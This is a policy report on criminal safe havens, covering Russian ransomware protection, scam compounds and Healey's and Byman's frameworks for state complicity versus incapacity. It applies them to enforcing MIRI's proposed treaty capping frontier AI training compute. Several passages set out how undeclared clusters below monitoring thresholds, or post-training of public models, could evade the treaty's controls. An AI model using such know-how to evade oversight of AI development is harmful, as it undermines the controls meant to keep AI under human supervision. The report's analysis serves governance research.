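# State-tolerated criminal safe havens and what they imply for a ban on frontier AI

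## What is a criminal safe haven, and why does it matter for an AI ban?

A criminal safe haven is a territory where offenders who harm people abroad face little risk of arrest, whatever the reason. Police in the victims' countries can open a case, name suspects and even charge them, but they cannot lawfully make arrests on foreign soil unless the government there agrees. Arrests therefore depend largely on the host state, the country where the offenders live and work.

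A host state may fail to act because of complicity or incapacity. Complicity means that the government, or officials who can bind it, could stop the activity but choose to protect, use or ignore it. Incapacity means that the government would stop the activity but lacks the control, money or skill to do so. The definition of a haven covers both because a victim abroad often cannot tell which is the reason. In either case, the request for help fails and the suspect stays free. Both can also occur in one place, for example where the national government wants a site closed but a local commander takes a share of its income.

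Two criminal businesses show how havens work. The first is ransomware. Attackers break into an organisation's network, copy its files, use software to scramble the originals and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency, for the key. Often they also threaten to publish the copies. They can do this from another continent with ordinary computers and an internet connection, so the main thing they need from a territory is freedom from arrest. Russia is the leading example of a territory that provides this.

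A scam compound is a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. Recruiters lure many of the workers with false job offers, and guards keep them inside while they pose as romantic partners or investment advisers to strangers abroad. Compounds have operated in Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, some of them inside special economic zones, where a state grants an investor lighter rules and often some powers of government. A compound is hard to hide because it has dormitories, fences, a power supply and a steady traffic of people, so its survival usually has little to do with secrecy.

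Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, is physically more like running a compound than a ransomware crew, because it needs a building, a lot of electricity and equipment that somebody has to ship in. If governments agreed to forbid such training, a non-state group might continue it in a territory whose government would not or could not interfere.

### What training a frontier model takes

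Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The long first stage of training is called pre-training, and later rounds that adapt the resulting model are called post-training.

Building a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The chips need networking equipment, cooling and so much electricity that power draw can help outsiders find a large site. Scher and colleagues also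 think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

Two units describe the scale. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computing went into it. An H100-equivalent measures speed: it is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which Scher and colleagues rate at 990 trillion operations a second. The relation between the two is simple:

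total FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × 9.9 × 10^14 × seconds of running time × share of rated speed achieved

Chips do not sustain their rated speed throughout a training run. Half is a reasonable assumption, and Scher and colleagues use it to estimate costs. At half speed, four thousand H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about six days and 10^25 in about two months. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the proposal, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4.

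### The MIRI proposal

In this report, an AI ban means an international agreement that forbids AI training above a set scale. Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed proposal for one. It aims to postpone artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

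They would prefer to limit models by what the models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing is the substitute, because inspectors can count it. The draft has three limits:

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7 days | 15 days |
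| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | 73 days | about 5 months |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | 2 years | 4 years |

The times given by the formula above explain why the draft also limits the size of unmonitored clusters. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Someone with a cluster of that size or smaller could escape routine inspection but would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft relies on this slowness to make large illegal runs impractical on unmonitored hardware.

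The protection is weaker for post-training, where sixteen chips could pass the 10^23 limit within months. That limit exists because the weights of many powerful models are already public. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using those models, but they hope to prevent large modifications. A group that wanted to alter a public model rather than build a new one could therefore break the ban with hardware too small to fall under the cluster rule.

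A training run could also be illegal without producing a frontier model. The limit is 10^24 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. It is set low to allow for better algorithms. On the trend the proposal cites, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would permit steadily more capable models. The proposal would restrict some AI research for the same reason. The rule would apply whatever a group's motive, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, even if the developers only want a better tool for fraud.

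The draft would give member states 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits but would have a new international agency receive the reports. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved.

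Scher and colleagues think that undeclared data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as about 10,000. For smaller sites they look to domestic authorities, who can search sales records, question technicians and send police after smuggled chips. A haven would do the most harm at this scale, which includes the 4,000 chips in the example above, because discovery depends largely on a host state that may not be looking. The estimate of 10,000 is a judgement about what intelligence services can do, so the range of sites that only the host state is likely to find could be wider or narrower.

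Detecting a violation would not be enough to stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent open ones. For open violations, they propose export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and their enforcement article ultimately allows cyber or military action against a site.

### Why the authors want a halt to reach every country

Part of their reasoning concerns competition. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They made these estimates in 2025 about catching up with the frontier at that time, and they say it is unclear how far that frontier was from superintelligence.

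Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone, so a ban could not fail even once. They compare their draft agreement with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which was worth having despite several failures. It generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it.

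The ban can work without every government signing first. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China is expected to attract nearly all other states and suppress dangerous development in the rest. But the proposal requires that no territory be beyond the reach of both persuasion and enforcement.

Whether one haven would defeat a ban depends on how far one accepts the authors' view of the danger. They do not try to prove that superintelligence would escape human control. They cite experts who differ widely, many of whom put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that even this is far too high. A reader who doubts the premise could treat a haven as a limited problem, as governments treat ransomware havens now, and tolerate some illegal training to avoid a war. Even on the authors' own account, the first breach would probably not be fatal, because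 they set the 10^24 limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. There might be time to respond, but how much is uncertain, because a group with thousands of chips could go well past the limit within weeks.

### The present legal position

No AI ban is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues repeated the point in an abstract published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026.

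The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not change this. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The voluntary accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. None of the four measures caps the size of a training run. The text leaves open the possibility of making them law later.

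Some American politicians want to go much further. On 23 September, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. As a national law, it would not by itself bind a host state elsewhere. Two months later, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to enact a ban, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, while Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

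The United States and China, which would have to lead MIRI's coalition, have agreed on something narrower than a ban. Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent did not describe it as a limit on training, and he said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in November it tightened the rules on chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Those controls can make training harder for particular buyers without making it illegal.

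Illegal training in a haven is therefore hypothetical, and how the law would treat it would depend on what states eventually signed. Under Article I of MIRI's draft, each member state "prohibits and prevents" work towards superintelligence within its borders, and under Article IV it does not permit anyone in its jurisdiction to train above the limits. A government that shelters an illegal site has clearly broken both promises. The case is harder to judge if a government has lost control of a border district, because it has not permitted the training in any ordinary sense but has not prevented it either.

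A model trained illegally in a criminal safe haven would be equally dangerous whether the host state was unwilling or unable to stop the training. If the distinction matters, it is because it affects what other states could justifiably do and what would work. Sanctions may persuade a government that is able to close the training site to do so, but they do not give a government without control of its territory the means to close it.

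## How can complicity be told from incapacity?

Host states rarely admit to sheltering criminals. They usually deny the activity or say they cannot stop it, and a government that truly could not stop it would say the same. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether a state is complicit by its conduct.

Cybersecurity researchers met this problem early, because the technical traces of an attack may lead to a computer in a particular country without showing who sat at it or who gave the orders. Jason Healey, who directed the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought that analysts spent too much effort on those traces. As Healey argued in *Beyond Attribution* (2012), policymakers may need to know who is to blame more than they need to know who did it. He would hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens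 carry out. To grade that responsibility he uses a scale of ten categories, which he had set out in *The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks* (2011):

| Category | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but is unable to stop the attack |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows about the attack and takes no official action |
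| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy, while they run the attack |
| 5. State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support, while they still run the attack |
| 6. State-coordinated | Coordinates private attackers, for example by proposing operational details |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act on its behalf |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who carry out the attack |
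| 9. State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct command |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private groups working together |

Criminals in a haven normally run their own operations, so most havens fall somewhere between the second and fifth categories on Healey's scale. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a European think tank, still uses the scale and counts an operation as state-backed only if it is rated "state-encouraged" or higher. By that definition, a government that merely ignores criminals is not backing them, even if they need nothing more from it.

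### The attacks on Estonia in 2007

Healey's example is the 2007 attacks on Estonian websites. That April the Estonian government removed a Soviet war monument from the centre of Tallinn. Russian-speaking protesters rioted for two nights, and attackers crashed Estonian websites by flooding them with requests. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, dates the first attacks, which were crude, to 26 April and a better coordinated wave to 4 May, with a peak on 9 May, a Russian national holiday.

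On 10 May, Estonian prosecutors asked Russia to help find cyber attackers who appeared to be on its territory. Russian prosecutors refused on 28 June. According to The Baltic Times' *Cyber attacks lead to war of words*, the two sides interpreted their legal assistance agreement differently, and the Estonian prosecutors took the refusal as a clear sign that Russia was unwilling to help.

The refusal makes the first two categories hard to defend, since both require a cooperative government. State-ignored is then the lowest category that fits, though some evidence supports a higher one. NATO StratCom COE points out that the attacks stopped at a precise time and coincided with other hostile Russian measures, including the sudden closure of rail links for supposed repairs. State coordination would explain this, but so would angry volunteers reacting to the same events as their government.

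One such volunteer, Konstantin Goloskokov of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi, later said that he had led several dozen IT specialists in the attacks and that they had acted without Nashi, The Moscow Times reported in *Nashi Activist Says He Led Estonia Cyberattacks*. Fox News reported that he was also an aide to a pro-Kremlin member of parliament, so the attacks would fit the state-encouraged category if his story were true. But RFE/RL (2009) quoted someone who had heard the politician make the original claim and thought that nobody present took it very seriously.

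Moscow denied involvement, and De Tomas Colatin's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)* reports no evidence connecting the Kremlin to the campaign. The scale therefore sets a minimum for Russia's responsibility but no maximum. Even the minimum is based on Russian officials' refusal to help an investigation, which came seven weeks after the attacks peaked. That refusal is little evidence of what they could have stopped in early May.

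Estonia could say much more exactly who was behind a later set of attacks, in which hackers accessed the personal data of around 10,000 people infected with COVID-19. Investigators identified three suspects who were serving in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, at the time, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Russian intelligence ramps up cyber pressure on the West*. If the investigators are right, the attacks were probably state-executed, because one of the suspects headed the unit, and a unit commander is less likely than a junior officer to be acting on his own.

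### Passive sponsorship

Research on terrorism separates complicity from incapacity more directly. Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, describes regimes that knowingly let a terrorist group raise money, recruit or find sanctuary but do not directly aid it. To count as a passive sponsor, a regime must have the capacity to stop the support or have "chosen not to develop this capacity". Byman excludes governments that do not know what is happening, those that try to suppress a group and fail, and those that want to act but lack the capacity.

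His Saudi case depends heavily on the words about choosing not to develop capacity. Before September 2001 Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not oversee its charities, some of whose money reached terrorists. It did not tax its citizens, so it often lacked the basic records that investigators need. Many of these gaps had been common knowledge for years, and the ruling family had made little effort to close them, though an outsider could reasonably have called this incapacity. Saudi Arabia began to cooperate more under American pressure after September 2001, but acted in earnest only after al-Qaeda attacked inside the kingdom in May 2003. It then tightened the rules on money transfers and charities and accepted American training.

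Byman also counts the United States as a passive sponsor. American sympathisers sent several hundred weapons a year to the Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. For part of the 1970s, the FBI ignored these sympathisers. American law also protected some of the fundraising, and a judge refused to extradite an IRA member who had killed a British soldier, ruling that the offence was political. The law did constrain officials, but their own government could change it. In 1986, under British pressure, President Reagan helped win Senate approval for a treaty that stopped violent acts from counting as political offences.

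Byman finds that passive support usually has some mix of three causes: domestic sympathy for the group, a belief that it poses little threat to the host, and minor consequences for doing nothing. Criminal businesses can add a fourth by providing income to the officials who leave them alone.

Byman's later paper, *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism* (2008), draws the boundary differently. It lists incapacity as a type of passive sponsorship, alongside knowing toleration and unconcern or ignorance. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition, which requires deliberate inaction, but it fits the cases, because several of the governments examined were partly unwilling and partly unable to act.

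### Will, means and control

A related difficulty is that Healey's scale is a single ranking but measures different things at different points. From the first category to the second, the government remains willing to stop attacks but becomes less able to. In the third it is unwilling, and the scale no longer measures ability, so a state that ignored an attack might or might not have been able to stop it. The steps from state-encouraged to state-ordered measure how far the state takes part. State-rogue-conducted adds another factor, the government's control of its own forces, and ranks above state-ordered, even though leaders who lost control of an officer seem less to blame than leaders who gave the order.

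It is more useful to assess a host state's will, means and control separately. Will is whether the people in charge want the activity stopped enough to accept the consequences of stopping it. Means are the money, skills, equipment and laws needed to stop it. Control is whether the state's officers can enter the place and enforce an order there. Healey's second category does not distinguish a lack of means from a lack of control. It would include both a police force that cannot trace a cryptocurrency payment and an army that cannot enter a valley held by a militia, but training would help the police far more than the army.

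A government's will and ability to remove a group also vary from group to group. Arsenault and Bacon, in *Eliminating terrorist safe havens*, argue that havens come from the interaction of a government's will and its capability, and that strong states have hosted them too, such as France, where Basque separatists long found refuge. The same scholars, writing as Grimm Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, treat Pakistan as several havens rather than one because the government's will and ability differ by group. Similarly, Lebanon's army was too weak to restrain Hizballah, the armed Shia movement, but it suppressed Fatah al-Islam, a jihadist group with little local support.

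The table applies the three questions to five situations. The entry for Russia is an inference from the Estonian case, and the others follow Byman's accounts.

| Host and activity | Will | Means | Control of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, attacks on Estonia, 2007 | Lacking | Probably adequate | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, al-Qaeda fundraising before September 2001 | Weak | Poor, partly by choice | Yes |
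| Lebanon, Fatah al-Islam | Strong | Adequate, at the cost of heavy casualties | Won by fighting |
| Lebanon, Hizballah | Of little effect either way | Inadequate | Not where Hizballah is dominant |
| Pakistan, militants in the tribal areas after 2001 | Mixed | Short of helicopters and training | Loose |

### What outsiders can observe

A host state's will to act is the hardest of the three to observe, but outsiders can give the state opportunities to act and watch how it responds.

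One test is to give the host specific information, such as a street address, a name or an account number, and see whether it acts. The host can then no longer plead ignorance, and it needs less skill to act. Russia did badly on this test in 2007. But a host may refuse for legal reasons, as in the IRA extradition case, or because it doubts the evidence. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, warns that investigators who infer a sponsor from motive can easily accuse an innocent state, because so many states have motives. Action can also mislead, if the host acts only on tips where it has nothing to lose.

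The test is also slow. Russia took 49 days to refuse Estonia's request, and in that time the 4,000 H100s in the earlier example would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, eight times the MIRI draft's limit.

Accepting help is a second sign of incapacity, but an ambiguous one. A government that lacks only means has good reason to welcome trainers, equipment and joint investigations. But Yemen took millions of dollars in American counterterrorism aid and worked with American forces while often being lenient towards jihadists whose targets were abroad. Such aid can give a government a reason not to solve the problem. Refusing help is also ambiguous, because a government willing to act might turn foreign officers away to avoid criticism at home. Yemen's government faced widespread criticism of this kind when word leaked that it had cooperated in a 2002 American strike on an al-Qaeda leader.

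It also matters whom the police arrest. Workers are easy to replace, so a raid on a scam compound that detains hundreds of them but no owner may leave the business intact. Pakistan similarly arrested Taliban members only under great pressure, and only those at lower levels. But a failure to arrest owners does not prove complicity, because they may live in another country or hide behind managers well enough that an honest prosecutor has no case. Arresting an owner can also be a favour to a rival with better connections. Even one good arrest does not settle the matter. Pakistan helped to capture senior al-Qaeda figures soon after 2001, but such arrests had stopped by 2008. It also released many of the radicals it had detained, so outsiders need to follow a case after the arrest.

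If police repeatedly arrive to find empty rooms, somebody has probably warned the occupants. Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, reportedly tipped off Islamist groups about operations against them. A leak is good evidence that someone inside is complicit, but a single bribed clerk can cause one, and lookouts can spot a convoy without inside help. A raid that does not leak may only mean that the target had stopped paying for protection.

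The remaining test is who owns the site. Land registers, business licences and electricity contracts may link it to a minister's relative or a police commander, who would have a reason to protect the business and perhaps the power to do so. Owners can hide their involvement by registering property in someone else's name. The test can also implicate innocent people, since a landlord may not know what a tenant does. Where the state owns most land, its ownership of the site is very weak evidence of complicity.

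### A host that feigns weakness or profits from it

A state can feign weakness most easily when criminals already share its aims. Canfil reasons that if a country's private hackers are skilled and sympathetic to the government, officials need only decline to prosecute or extradite them. They can promise to cooperate and then say they cannot find the culprits. He suggests identifying in advance which states have the incentive and opportunity to use private hackers, then comparing that list with the forensic evidence from a particular attack. This could narrow the list of suspects, but a state that fits the profile may still be telling the truth. The method would also miss a government that tolerates hackers only for a share of the proceeds.

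A more general check is to look at how the state performs when its own interests are at stake. After 23 jihadists escaped from a Yemeni jail, apparently with help from officers of the country's leading counterterrorism force, the government pressured tribes, increased its intelligence work and recaptured or killed some of the escapees. It therefore had some capacity to act, but catching a few fugitives is easier than policing a province, so the comparison works best when the two tasks are alike.

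A state's weakness can also be both real and chosen. Pakistan long ran its tribal areas through local leaders whom it rewarded for cooperating, a system it inherited from colonial rule. As a result, the government had few institutions of its own there. Such an arrangement is cheap and gives the state an excuse when foreign governments complain. By 2008 the weakness was real, and militants in the tribal areas had killed hundreds of soldiers, security personnel, officials and other civilians.

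Byman proposes judging a regime by its effort rather than its absolute capability. Effort is visible over a year or two in budgets, new laws and the number of trained investigators. By this standard, a government that keeps itself weak is complicit, even though it could not close the site tomorrow. Other states may be justified in pressing it harder than a government that was always too poor to act, but they should not expect quick results, because it still lacks the police it needs.

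### A willing capital and complicit local officials

Byman distinguishes the central government from bureaucracies that act on their own and from powerful social groups, either of which may support a group that the central government opposes. He adds that leaders may choose not to know what their subordinates are doing.

Pakistan's ISI shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell complicity from incapacity. Some observers believed its officers helped jihadist groups without the approval of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. William Milam, a former American ambassador, thought Musharraf firmly controlled the agency, and other officials noted that its reputation as a rogue service helped him keep Western goodwill. Musharraf had replaced several of its leaders with loyalists, which suggests he could command the top of the organisation, but Byman is less sure that he controlled the lower ranks.

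The answer depends largely on whether the central government can remove whoever protects the criminals. If a president can dismiss a complicit police chief but leaves him in place, the president is complicit too. If removing the protector would mean war with a militia that holds the district, the central government lacks capacity, even if the militia is complicit. Many cases will fall between these. Reining in the ISI, for instance, risked angering an organisation whose loyalty the regime needed for other purposes. This test doesn't settle legal responsibility, because international law has its own rules for attributing an officer's acts to a state and for due diligence.

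Sometimes a second government, below the national one, runs the area where the haven is. In Iraq in 2008, the Kurdistan Regional Government tolerated the PKK, a Kurdish group fighting Turkey, without Baghdad's formal support, and Baghdad could not control the regional authorities. In such cases, outsiders have to test each authority separately for complicity or incapacity. Myanmar's border enclaves, discussed later, raise the same difficulty.

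A national government that cannot send police into a district may still control the power line, customs post or banks that serve it. This matters more for a compound or a large data centre than for a ransomware crew. If the government does not use that control to cut off a site it says it wants closed, its claim of incapacity is harder to believe. The inference is weaker if the power line also supplies homes and hospitals, or if the site can run on its own generators.

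## Why are ransomware groups safe in Russia?

Ransomware groups in Russia appear to have an unwritten bargain with the state. They avoid Russian victims, the police mostly leave them alone, and some groups do favours for the security services. Researchers infer this from the groups' choice of victims, leaked messages and the record of arrests. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the bargain than for others.

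Russia would probably have many hackers even without any bargain between them and the state. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) notes that many former Soviet countries have good technical universities but few well-paid technical jobs for their graduates. Ukraine has skilled hackers too, but its police have joined international investigations that led to arrests, while Russian police have made little effort to pursue hackers.

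### Sparing victims close to home

Some groups write the exemption for Russia into their software. Nershi and Grossman reproduce a list of 17 keyboard languages from one strain, which shut itself down if it found any of them on an infected computer. Most are languages of the former Soviet Union, though Syrian Arabic is also included. Ukrainian and Georgian are on the list too, so it is not simply a list of Russia's allies. The list could reflect an old habit of avoiding any police force that might reach the gang, which would require no deal with the Kremlin.

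Many gangs rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Since May 2024, gangs have also barred affiliates from attacking the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Brazil, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025). This newer exemption looks more political, because a hacker in Russia has little to fear from the Brazilian police unless Moscow wants to please Brazil. But the same report counts 100 Indian victims on extortion websites in 2024, more than in any other Asian country. Either some gangs break the rule or gangs elsewhere attacked most of those victims.

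Hackers benefit from sparing Russian victims because, as long as they stay in Russia, they have only the Russian authorities to fear. Article 61 of the Russian constitution bars the extradition of citizens. Other countries have similar rules, but a state that refuses to extradite a suspect can still try him at home, which Russia rarely does.

Russia has reportedly sometimes hired hackers who were wanted abroad. Nershi and Grossman describe a Russian hacker named Belan, whom American prosecutors charged in 2012. A European country arrested him in 2013, but he fled to Russia before it could extradite him. According to a later American indictment, two officers of the FSB, Russia's main security service, recruited him to break into Yahoo, told him about the American case against him and let him profit from the attack.

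### Favours and protection

The most detailed evidence of favours comes from Conti, a gang that attacked more than 1,000 victims in under two years, including Ireland's health service. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Conti's leaders declared support for Russia. A Ukrainian member then apparently passed the gang's internal messages to a researcher, who published them. Nershi and Grossman examined more than 60,000 of these messages, dating back to January 2021. Most are about the everyday running of a business with 65 to 100 members, including salaries, time off and complaints about long hours.

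A few exchanges concern the state. In one, a manager called Mango tells Conti's leader, Stern, that the FSB wants material from Bellingcat, an investigative organisation that was looking into the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The two agree to help because they are "patriots", and they later hand over stolen documents. In another, a government insider tells Stern that Russian police have reopened a case against Conti at America's request. The insider assures him that nobody will investigate seriously, but advises him to lie low for at least ten days.

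If the insider was right, the police had a case and somebody had decided not to pursue it. That would be strong evidence of protection, but the claim is hearsay within a criminal gang, whose members had reasons to exaggerate their connections.

The chats often don't make clear who proposed a favour or whether anyone was paid. One member gave the GRU a list to review and knew that his contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future could not tell whether he was an SVR informant or was bribing its officers. Conti also broke into Academi, an American military contractor, but nobody knows whether it was ordered to. The summary of Recorded Future's report describes "direct, tasking-level coordination" between gang leaders and intelligence intermediaries, but the body calls the evidence of tasking in Conti's case anecdotal. Stanford FSI's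 *New Paper*, a later summary of Nershi and Grossman's research, concludes that Conti generally operated independently of the state.

American and British officials make stronger claims about Evil Corp, a Moscow gang built around the family of its leader, Maksim Yakubets. When the US Treasury sanctioned the gang in December 2019, it said that Yakubets was working for the FSB as of 2017 and was seeking a licence to handle classified information by April 2018, according to Kharon's *Russian 'Evil Corp' Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged*. Britain's National Crime Agency said in *Evil Corp* (2024) that Russian intelligence had tasked the gang with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019.

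According to the British account, Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, protected the gang. He was a former senior officer in a secretive FSB unit and introduced the gang to intelligence officials. After the 2019 sanctions, he provided senior members with security and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them.

These claims come from governments hostile to Moscow and rest partly on unpublished intelligence. Sanctions do not require proof at a criminal trial. The two governments share information, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the governments name people, dates and relationships that Russia could dispute. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the Russian embassy in London did not respond to a request for comment.

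The British agency wrote that Evil Corp's ties went far beyond the usual relationship of "protection, payoffs and racketeering". By that description, most gangs deal with officials who mainly want money.

### Do attacks rise before elections?

Nershi and Grossman tested whether attacks by Russia-based groups increase before elections in Western democracies, because such a pattern might indicate that the Russian state influences ransomware more widely. Their dataset, drawn from a security company's records and the websites where gangs threaten to publish stolen data, covers 4,194 victims in 102 countries between May 2019 and May 2022. Eight of the 55 gangs were based in Russia, and these accounted for 1,910 of the victims.

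The test covered the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy. Nershi and Grossman counted each country's daily attacks and estimated how many more occurred shortly before an election. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for months in which attacks rose everywhere. The table gives the estimated extra attacks per day, with the standard error in brackets as a measure of uncertainty.

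| Period before an election | Russia-based groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.21 (0.22) |
| Two months | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.16) |
| Three months | 0.42 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.12) |

Only the increases for Russia-based groups are statistically significant. The one-month figure is better read as roughly one extra attack every four days. Nershi and Grossman describe it as a 26.6% higher chance of an attack, but they measured the number of attacks.

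The comparison with other groups is meant to rule out a financial explanation, since gangs everywhere should attack more if victims pay more readily before an election. But the estimates for the other groups are also positive, and so uncertain that the true increase could be as large as the one for Russia-based groups. The contrast is clearer in a second version of the test, which measured only whether a country suffered any attack on a given day. In the three months before an election, the daily chance of an attack rose by about nine percentage points for Russia-based groups and one point for the others.

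The study also covers only five elections, because one of its six countries, Britain, held no national election in the period. One of the five was Italy's presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates voted but the public did not. More than half of the victims were American, so the 2020 presidential election probably influences the result heavily. The adjustment for calendar months removes only increases that all six countries share, so if ransomware surged in the United States that autumn for unrelated reasons, part of the surge would look like an election effect. The comparison group also includes gangs of unknown origin, some of which may be Russian.

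Even if the increase is real, it does not necessarily mean that the Kremlin ordered attacks. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly before elections, and attacks on media, finance, energy and utility companies fell. Most of the increase was in attacks on other organisations. Nershi and Grossman think that hackers the state hires before elections may reuse their break-in methods for private profit. They call the support for this tentative, and an ordinary crime wave could produce the same pattern. They also expected Russia-based groups to attack richer companies, because they assumed the state gave the groups resources, but found no evidence that the groups did so.

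Stanford FSI adds that companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the 2022 invasion were more likely to suffer attacks in the following months. The state may have wanted revenge, but patriotic hackers could also have chosen these targets on their own.

### Whom Russia arrests

In January 2022, Russian authorities arrested alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil after an appeal from the American government. According to Nershi and Grossman, many observers saw the arrests as an attempt to gain leverage over Western countries before the invasion of Ukraine, which began the following month.

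Courts in St Petersburg eventually convicted eight defendants. In October 2024, a military court found four of them guilty of illegal dealing in means of payment, and two of those four also guilty of using and distributing malicious software, according to *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (Dissent, 2024), which translates a Kommersant article. The sentences included terms of four and a half and five years in a penal colony.

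In June 2025 another court gave the other four defendants five-year sentences but freed them immediately because of time served in pre-trial detention. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that they were convicted of fraud with stolen payment cards, which was unrelated to REvil's best-known ransomware attacks. Connor Jones of The Register reported that the court also ordered the seizure of more than $1 million from one of them.

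These punishments were real, though lenient for members of such a gang. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* says the victims in the second case were mainly American, so Russian courts do sometimes punish crimes against foreigners. The narrow charges may also have had an innocent cause, since prosecutors would have needed evidence from foreign victims to prove extortion abroad, and American help was unlikely once the war had begun.

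Russian authorities moved much faster against Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two related services, which the American government accused of laundering more than $1 billion. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own investigation and said it had detained nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million. The alleged leader was still in custody that December.

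In April 2025 police arrested two executives of Aeza, a company that rented servers to criminals, for allegedly hosting an online drug market. Aeza had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, so being useful to the state did not protect its executives.

Conti's leaders have fared better. In May 2025, Germany announced that four more suspects from Conti and the related Trickbot gang were on the EU's most-wanted list, including men it identified as Stern and Mango. The announcement was part of Operation Endgame, a police campaign discussed in the next section. Recorded Future, whose study ends in September 2025, had seen no Russian action against any of the four. Conti's circle has not been entirely safe, however. Russian media reported the arrest of another alleged Trickbot member in July 2024, and leaked chats mention other detentions.

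### "Controlled impunity"

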